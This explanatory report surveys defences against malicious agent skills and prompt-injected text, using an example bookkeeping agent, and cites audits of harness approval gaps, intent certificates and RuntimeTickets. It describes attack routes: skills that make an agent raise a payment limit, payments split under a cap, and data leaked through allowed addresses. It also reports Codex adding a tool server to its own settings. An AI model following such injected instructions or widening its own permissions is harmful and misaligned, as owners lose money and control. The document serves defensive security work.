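The main argument for trained ranking is that it can cover situations no rule addresses. The 500-euro hold checks only one number. A model that can infer what the owner wants might detect that a formatting skill shouldn't access account numbers, even if the owner never thought of that. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes this a general aim, saying that models need good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Trained ranking also requires little work from small firms, which may not have anyone to write detailed policies or sign worksheets.

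The main argument against training models to respect privilege levels is that it makes them more likely to obey those levels but doesn't guarantee it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as one of several layers of protection.

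Small failure rates add up when an agent does the same job many times. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting each false account change, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of accepting at least one of 100 such changes. The independence assumption may understate the risk, because an attacker who finds wording that works on one firm's agent can send it to every firm that uses the same model.

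## Permissions and approvals enforced outside the model

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's model accepts one of those hundred false account changes. The firm loses money only if another component then releases the payment. To protect the firm, that component must not take its rules from the text that misled the model. It has to read the account and the amount from the agent's request, but it should get the limit, the list of known accounts and the record of approvals from storage that neither the agent nor a skill can write to.

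Security advice addressed to the model isn't enforced outside the model. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep such advice in text files, and text that loads later can override it because only the model applies the advice.

### Moving the payment limit to the payment service

The owner could move the 500-euro limit from the settings file to the payment company's server, and would then change it by logging in from a phone. The agent would have a separate credential that lets it request payments but not change the limit.

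The tidying skill again leads the agent to write 50,000 into the old settings file, and the attacker sends an invoice for 49,000 euros. When the agent requests the payment, the payment service compares the amount with the 500-euro limit, regardless of how the model interprets the approval rules. The service holds the payment and asks the owner to approve it, showing the payee and amount taken directly from the request.

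The service can also enforce the rule about new accounts. If it keeps a list of accounts that the owner has approved and holds payments to any other account, a payment of 450 euros to a thief also has to wait. This closes the gap below the limit that the false approval exploited. It also protects against the skill that has the agent copy a new account number into a supplier's record, because the service doesn't consult that record.

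The separation fails if the agent can act as the owner. If the agent controls a browser where the owner is logged in to the payment service, it could raise the limit there. A limit on single payments also does not cap the total, since the agent could send 49,000 euros as 98 payments of 500 euros. The owner would need a daily limit as well.

### Settings that third parties can only tighten

Many rules, such as which files an agent may edit, have no outside service to enforce them, so the harness has to. Its settings may come from the owner, an organisation, a project and several plugins. It can combine them safely by always applying the strictest, as Rajagopalan and Rao's system does with policies. If the owner's setting for payments is "ask" and a plugin's is "allow", the harness asks. If the plugin's setting is "deny", the harness refuses. A plugin's author can therefore make the agent less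 useful but can't remove one of the owner's checks.

The order in which Claude Code applies deny, ask and allow rules comes close to this. But once the owner has trusted the folder, a project's allow rule takes effect if the owner has no rule about that action. The owner therefore needs a rule for every action that matters.

Precedence also works only if the agent can't edit the highest-ranking file. In Forever Security's tests, Codex added a tool server to its own computer-wide settings, and no order of precedence would have helped.

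Some harnesses let a skill's author loosen the rules directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 11 open-source agents for *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* and found that Qwen Code turns the list of tools in a skill's header into automatic approval rules. OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, and Pochi automatically approves the loading of skills because it classes this as a read-only operation. These were the only cases in the audit where a harness treated something differently because it came from a skill, and in each case the harness granted more permission.

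Subagents need the same restriction. If a plugin could set how strictly the harness checks the plugin's subagent, the plugin's author would decide when the owner is asked for approval. A safe harness would give the subagent the permission mode of the session that started it, or a stricter one.

The owner still has to trust the harness's code, the write protection on the settings files and every account that can change them.

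### What stricter approval modes stopped

Wang and colleagues also tested whether strict settings work in practice. They searched each agent's code for paths by which text in a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. They confirmed 104 vulnerable paths under permissive settings, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model in every agent. For each path, they observed a harmful effect, such as a disclosed file.

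Eight of the agents, accounting for 89 of the paths, had configurable approval settings. The researchers reran the same skills under the strictest settings that worked with no person present. Requests for approval were then refused or left waiting, but 31 of the 89 paths remained exploitable.

| Agent | Vulnerable paths, permissive settings | Still exploitable, strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
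| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |

The 35 percent is a share of code paths, so it doesn't mean that a third of malicious skills get past approval. The figure also depends heavily on OpenClaw. Across the other seven agents, 9 of 65 paths (14 percent) remained exploitable.

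The approval settings stopped only some of the remaining 58 paths. According to the logs, the harness blocked 40. In the other 18, the attack didn't happen again, possibly because the model took different steps. Excluding those 18, 31 of 71 paths survived, or 44 percent.

In nine of the surviving cases, the user's rule covered the action but the harness never checked the rule. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules denying commands and file changes but did not load them at startup. OpenClaw's default way of running local commands skipped the approval check. A user who wrote these rules would reasonably have thought they were working.

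In the other 22 cases, the rule didn't cover the operation. OpenClaw's approval settings applied to commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files, which accounts for 19 of the 22 cases. Hermes Agent blocked its terminal tool, but its file-search tool started its own shell. Reading was the least protected activity, with 14 of 20 file-disclosure paths still open. This is partly because approval policies tend to treat reading as harmless.

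Wang and colleagues recommend putting checks at points shared by every route to an operation. If the bookkeeping agent can pay through either a payment tool or a browser, a limit at the payment service covers both routes, while a rule about the tool misses payments made through the browser.

The test shows whether the harness has a working approval gate, but not whether people make good decisions when asked for approval, because nobody was there to answer the prompts. The researchers also had to assemble some of the strict settings themselves. For Pi Coding Agent, they adapted an example from its developers, so its ordinary users may have less protection than the table suggests.

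### Permissions limited to the current task

Fixed settings must allow everything an agent may legitimately need. The bookkeeping agent needs permission to make payments, so it has that permission even when the owner has only asked it to tidy May's invoices. Several researchers have tried to limit an agent's permissions to what its current task requires.

Progent, which performed well in the comparison by Weng and colleagues, checks each tool call against a policy. This leaves a gap for skills that include scripts. Gao, Liu and He (2026) explain in *RUNTIMETICKETS* that when a script sends data out, a system that monitors tool calls receives only the command that started the script. They also list Progent among the defences that nobody had tested on skills.

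*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) derives permissions from the user's latest request. A gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, turns the request into a short-lived "intent certificate" that lists the permitted kinds of action, the data they may access and the effects they may have. Attachments, tool outputs and the agent's memory can't authorise anything because only the user's own message can, and neither could a skill's claim that the firm has approved something.

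The certificate can only narrow the permissions that the agent already has:

*P*_session(*u*) ⪯ *P*_static(*a*)

Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the connected application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". If the owner asks for tidying, the gateway hides the payment tool and refuses any direct call to it. It also checks the details of permitted actions, so if a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway rejects one of 2,350. If a user asks to find duplicate records and delete the one they pick, the request needs two certificates, and the gateway issues the second only after the user has picked.

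The design guarantees that the agent stays within its existing permissions, even if a model wrote a bad certificate. But it keeps the agent within the user's request only if the certificate is accurate and the tools' declared effects are correct. When the owner asks the agent to pay May's invoices, the certificate has to allow payments, but whether it allows new accounts depends on how the gateway interprets the request. The owner also has to trust the gateway itself, the existing permissions and the separation of the user's messages from all other text.

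In a test with 176 synthetic tasks and certificates written by the researchers, the gateway no longer offered the agent unjustified high-risk tools or accepted actions outside the request. Without certificates, it had done one or the other in every attack. Even then, no unsafe action was carried out, because the existing controls sent risky changes to a person for review.

The certificates also didn't reduce the number of interruptions. The agent finished about 43 percent of legitimate tasks without involving a person, whether or not it used certificates. Without certificates, the other 57 percent went to review. With them, 43 percent went to review and 14 percent led to a request for clarification.

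Zhu and Wang then ran 306 trials in which real models produced the certificates and chose the actions. Again no unsafe action was completed, but the gateway accepted between 9 and 27 percent of improper requests as drafts for a person to review. Reading the certificates more strictly removed these drafts but substantially reduced the number of completed tasks. These tasks were also synthetic, and both researchers list a company, Accentrust, among their affiliations, so the results need independent confirmation.

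*SkillScope*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines a skill before anyone uses it. It judges a sensitive action *a* against a user's request *p*:

OverPriv(*a*, *p*) = Sensitive(*a*) and (not Authorised(*a*, *p*) or Unnecessary(*a*, *p*))

The system tests whether an action is necessary by removing it and running the skill again. If the skill still does what the user asked, the action was unnecessary. For example, one real skill tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them. It also has the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the user's command history, neither of which is needed for the chart.

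The system scored 94.5 percent on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, in a test on 200 human-labelled skills. It then found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, just under 10 percent. That share is far higher than the share of skills known to be malicious because it also includes carelessly designed ones.

Wu and colleagues rewrite the skill so that an excessive action runs only when the task calls for it. They don't delete the action because another task may need it. In their test, this removed 88.6 percent of the excessive actions, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. If the rewritten step is an instruction and not code, the model presumably still has to follow the new condition, so this part of the protection isn't fully outside the model.

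The removal test would also have trouble with the bookkeeping agent. If the owner asks it to pay an invoice and the skill leads it to pay a thief's account, removing that payment leaves the invoice unpaid, so the payment looks necessary. Only the authorisation check could catch it.

### Limits fixed before a skill runs

Gao and colleagues designed their system, RuntimeTickets, to prevent a malicious skill's harmful effect while still letting the harmless version of the same skill do its job. A useful defence must do both, since a system could achieve the first goal by blocking every skill or the second by allowing every skill.

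Suppose the owner asks the agent to tidy May's invoices and email a summary to the firm's accountant. The host (the trusted software that runs the agent) already has a general list of permitted recipients. Before the skill runs, the host fixes a "ticket" with narrower limits for this task. An outgoing message *e* has to meet three conditions:

- recipient(*e*) = the accountant
- object(*e*) passes the host's check for a valid summary
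- amount already sent + amount(*e*) ≤ the amount the task needs, here one summary

If a malicious skill also emails a file of passwords to the accountant's address, a list of permitted recipients would let the email through. The ticket stops it because the file isn't a valid summary and the task allows only one message.

A language model proposes the ticket after reading the task and the skill, so hostile text in the skill can influence the proposal. The host therefore rejects any permission beyond its general list. It then tests that the ticket allows a valid delivery and refuses an invalid object and every other recipient. If no proposal passes, the general list applies. Once the host has fixed the ticket, a gate with no model in it decides on each message, refusing any that breaks a condition and holding any that it can't check.

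Gao and colleagues built 60 pairs of malicious and harmless skills from published collections. They tested the gate on pairs whose harm involved sending something out, using two models and two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

| Defence | Harmful messages let through, share of attempted attacks | Harmful messages let through, share of all attack runs | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
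| Fixed list of recipients | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns differ because the agents often didn't attempt the harmful message. When the attack used the task's own recipient, the fixed list let it through in 31.3 percent of runs. In a smaller test on Claude Code, SkillGuard, a defence designed for skills, let 22.2 percent of attack runs through because it checked the type of command but not its destination.

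Two scanners that checked all 60 pairs before any run also made both kinds of error. Cisco's scanner admitted 18.3 percent of the malicious skills and rejected 20.0 percent of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector admitted only 1.7 percent of the malicious skills but rejected 53.3 percent of the harmless ones.

The tickets did not visibly reduce the agents' usefulness. Agents delivered the requested result in 68.4 percent of harmless runs with tickets and 66.7 percent with no gate. The rate with the fixed list was 5.7 percent, which is odd because the list permits at least as much as a ticket does. Earlier messages may have used up the allowance in those runs, or the agents may have behaved differently.

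A better reason to be careful with the zeros is that the host's description of the task already contained all three conditions, and the model only linked them to lines in the skill. The results therefore show that precise limits work, but not that a model can write them. Another reason is that the published attacks used encryption and the legitimate deliveries didn't, which made some attacks easier to tell from legitimate deliveries.

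The 60 pairs include five that weaken access controls and three that disable safeguards, but the researchers did not test the gate on these. The gate would not stop a skill from raising a payment limit in a local file, because that edit sends nothing out. A similar gate at the payment service could still stop the resulting payment.

The owner has to trust the host's description of the task, its general list, the code that checks each message and the network connection that every message passes through. The owner doesn't have to trust the agent, the skill or the model that proposes the ticket.

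### Approvals that cover what an action depends on

Suppose the owner reads a script that pays the month's invoices, approves it and lets the agent run it every month. The harness stores the script's hash and checks it before each run. But the script reads the payment limit from a separate file. If the tidying skill has the agent change that file, the script's hash still matches, so the harness runs the script with the changed limit.

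Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, demonstrated almost exactly this on a copy of a public software project. The approved file contained the rules for deciding whether a change could go ahead, and a second file held the thresholds. Editing one line in the second file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved file found nothing wrong.

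To prevent this, an approval has to cover every file in the project that the action is set up to read. Hossen calls these files the authority set, *A*(*R*, *t*), where *R* is the state of the project's files and *t* is the task. An approval covering a set of files *S* is sound if *S* ⊇ *A*(*R*, *t*), so that no file is missing, and exact if *S* = *A*(*R*, *t*), so that unrelated edits don't invalidate it. The harness combines the hashes of all these files, and a change to any of them requires a new approval.

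Such changes are common in ordinary work. In the histories of 20 public projects, 542 commits (saved sets of changes) altered a file that the approved action read, and 296 of them (54.6 percent) left the approved file itself unchanged. One project contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6 percent.

An approval that covered the full set of files would require more prompts. It would have lapsed on 542 of 5,251 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 for an approval of the main file alone. Standing approvals in Claude Code and Codex match only the text of a command, so changes to these files would not end them. Approving a complete snapshot of the project also covers these files, but any edit to the project then ends the approval.

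Agents did not reliably list all the necessary files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approval records for four tasks, and 59 of the 62 records were complete. Two of the three failures were Claude Code's records for a deployment that used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. These records included none of the 42 Terraform files, but both contained a correctly calculated hash, so nothing in them looked wrong. The harness should therefore calculate the hash itself and take the list of files from the tool's own record of its inputs or from a list that someone has reviewed.

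The owner then has to trust that list, the stored approval and the harness that checks and runs the script. The approval doesn't cover anything outside the project's files, such as packages that the script downloads. The harness has to run the same copy that it checked, or an attacker could change a file between the check and the run.

An approval can also go wrong when the name in the prompt points to something the user doesn't expect. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a case in which six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home folder through a link in the project folder. Their approval prompts showed only the link's name. In Commey's system, a separate program identifies the file, program or address a request will affect before asking for approval. Each approval covers only that object and the details of that request, has a time limit and can be used once.

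The system let 2 of 74 attacks succeed and held another 14 for a person to review. A simple list of permitted tools let 66 succeed. The system also completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Seven workflows are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that small restrictions can add up over a long job. Commey assumes that the policy writer, the reviewer, the operating system's core and the program that handles requests can all be trusted. The tests don't cover cases where a persuasive description leads the reviewer to approve something harmful.

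For the bookkeeping agent, an approval to pay should specify the account, the amount and the invoice. If a skill has the agent change the account number after the owner approves the payment, the approval no longer matches the payment, and the payment service refuses to make it.

### Trust tiers for skills

Jiang and colleagues list trust tiers, sandboxing and provenance among the ways to govern skills. A trust tier limits what a skill may do, based on how much reason the owner has to trust it. Metere's levels for signed skills work similarly. The owner of the bookkeeping agent might let an unreviewed skill read invoices and a reviewed one edit them, but allow neither to make payments.

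Assigning each skill a tier is simpler than writing a policy for every task, and it suits an owner who installs many skills. But the same action may be right for one task and excessive for another, so the owner would still need limits for each task within a tier.

A tier should also apply to only one exact version of an add-on. One Codex add-on stole login tokens after a harmful update, and a system that promoted add-ons for good behaviour might have given it more access just before that update.

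### Approval by habit

Any design that leaves decisions to the owner depends on how carefully the owner makes them. Wang and colleagues write that users typically switch on automatic approval for long jobs, because answering a prompt for every tool call defeats the purpose of leaving the agent to work. Zhu and Wang's threat model includes an attacker who sends many plausible requests to wear reviewers out. They therefore count an improper draft as a failure as soon as the gateway accepts it, whether or not anyone later approves it.

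The best response is to ask for approval less often. A fixed rule should block the tidying skill's attempt to make a payment without prompting anyone. If the firm pays forty invoices a month and two of them name new accounts, the payment service should prompt the owner only for those two. The owner is probably more likely to read two prompts than forty, especially if each shows the new account number and the supplier's previous one. However, none of the tests above measured how people respond to fewer or clearer prompts.

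### Who writes the policy

Policies are hard to write, even for specialists. Hossen began with 30 candidate lists of the files behind an approved action. Auditors left 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded 10, including 7 they couldn't complete. The gaps in OpenClaw's approval settings show that developers also overlook whole types of operation.

A small firm can avoid much of this work by starting with the few actions it can't undo. For the bookkeeping agent, it needs a list of suppliers' accounts and limits on each payment and on the daily total, which it probably knows already. Any action the policy doesn't cover should require approval or fail. This default is much less practical for a coding agent, which may need a different program or website for every job.

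Letting a model write the policy saves effort but brings back some of the original problem, because text can influence the model. The intent certificates reduce this risk by showing the model only the user's message. In RuntimeTickets the model also reads the skill, so the risk remains, and the host's general list limits what the policy can allow. A stricter list gives more protection. If the list allows payments of up to 500 euros to any account, a misled model can write a policy that permits payments to a thief's account and still complies with the list. The owner should therefore write the list's payment rules by hand and let a model only narrow them.

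### Permitted actions that serve the wrong person

No permission check can determine whether a permitted action is in the owner's interest. Both attacks that got past Commey's system hid a secret in traffic to an address that the policy allowed. Similarly, a dishonest supplier whose account is on the approved list could send an invoice for work it never did. If the tidying skill includes a claim that someone has already checked this supplier's invoices, the agent pays, and the permission check doesn't stop it because the account, the amount and the approval list are all in order.

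The payment service could stop some of these payments by requiring a matching purchase order that the owner had entered separately. If it also pays invoices without one, the limit on the daily total reduces the possible loss, and a delay before the money leaves gives the owner time to notice. If the owner has also been deceived and enters a false order or approves a thief's account, the payment service will still send the money.
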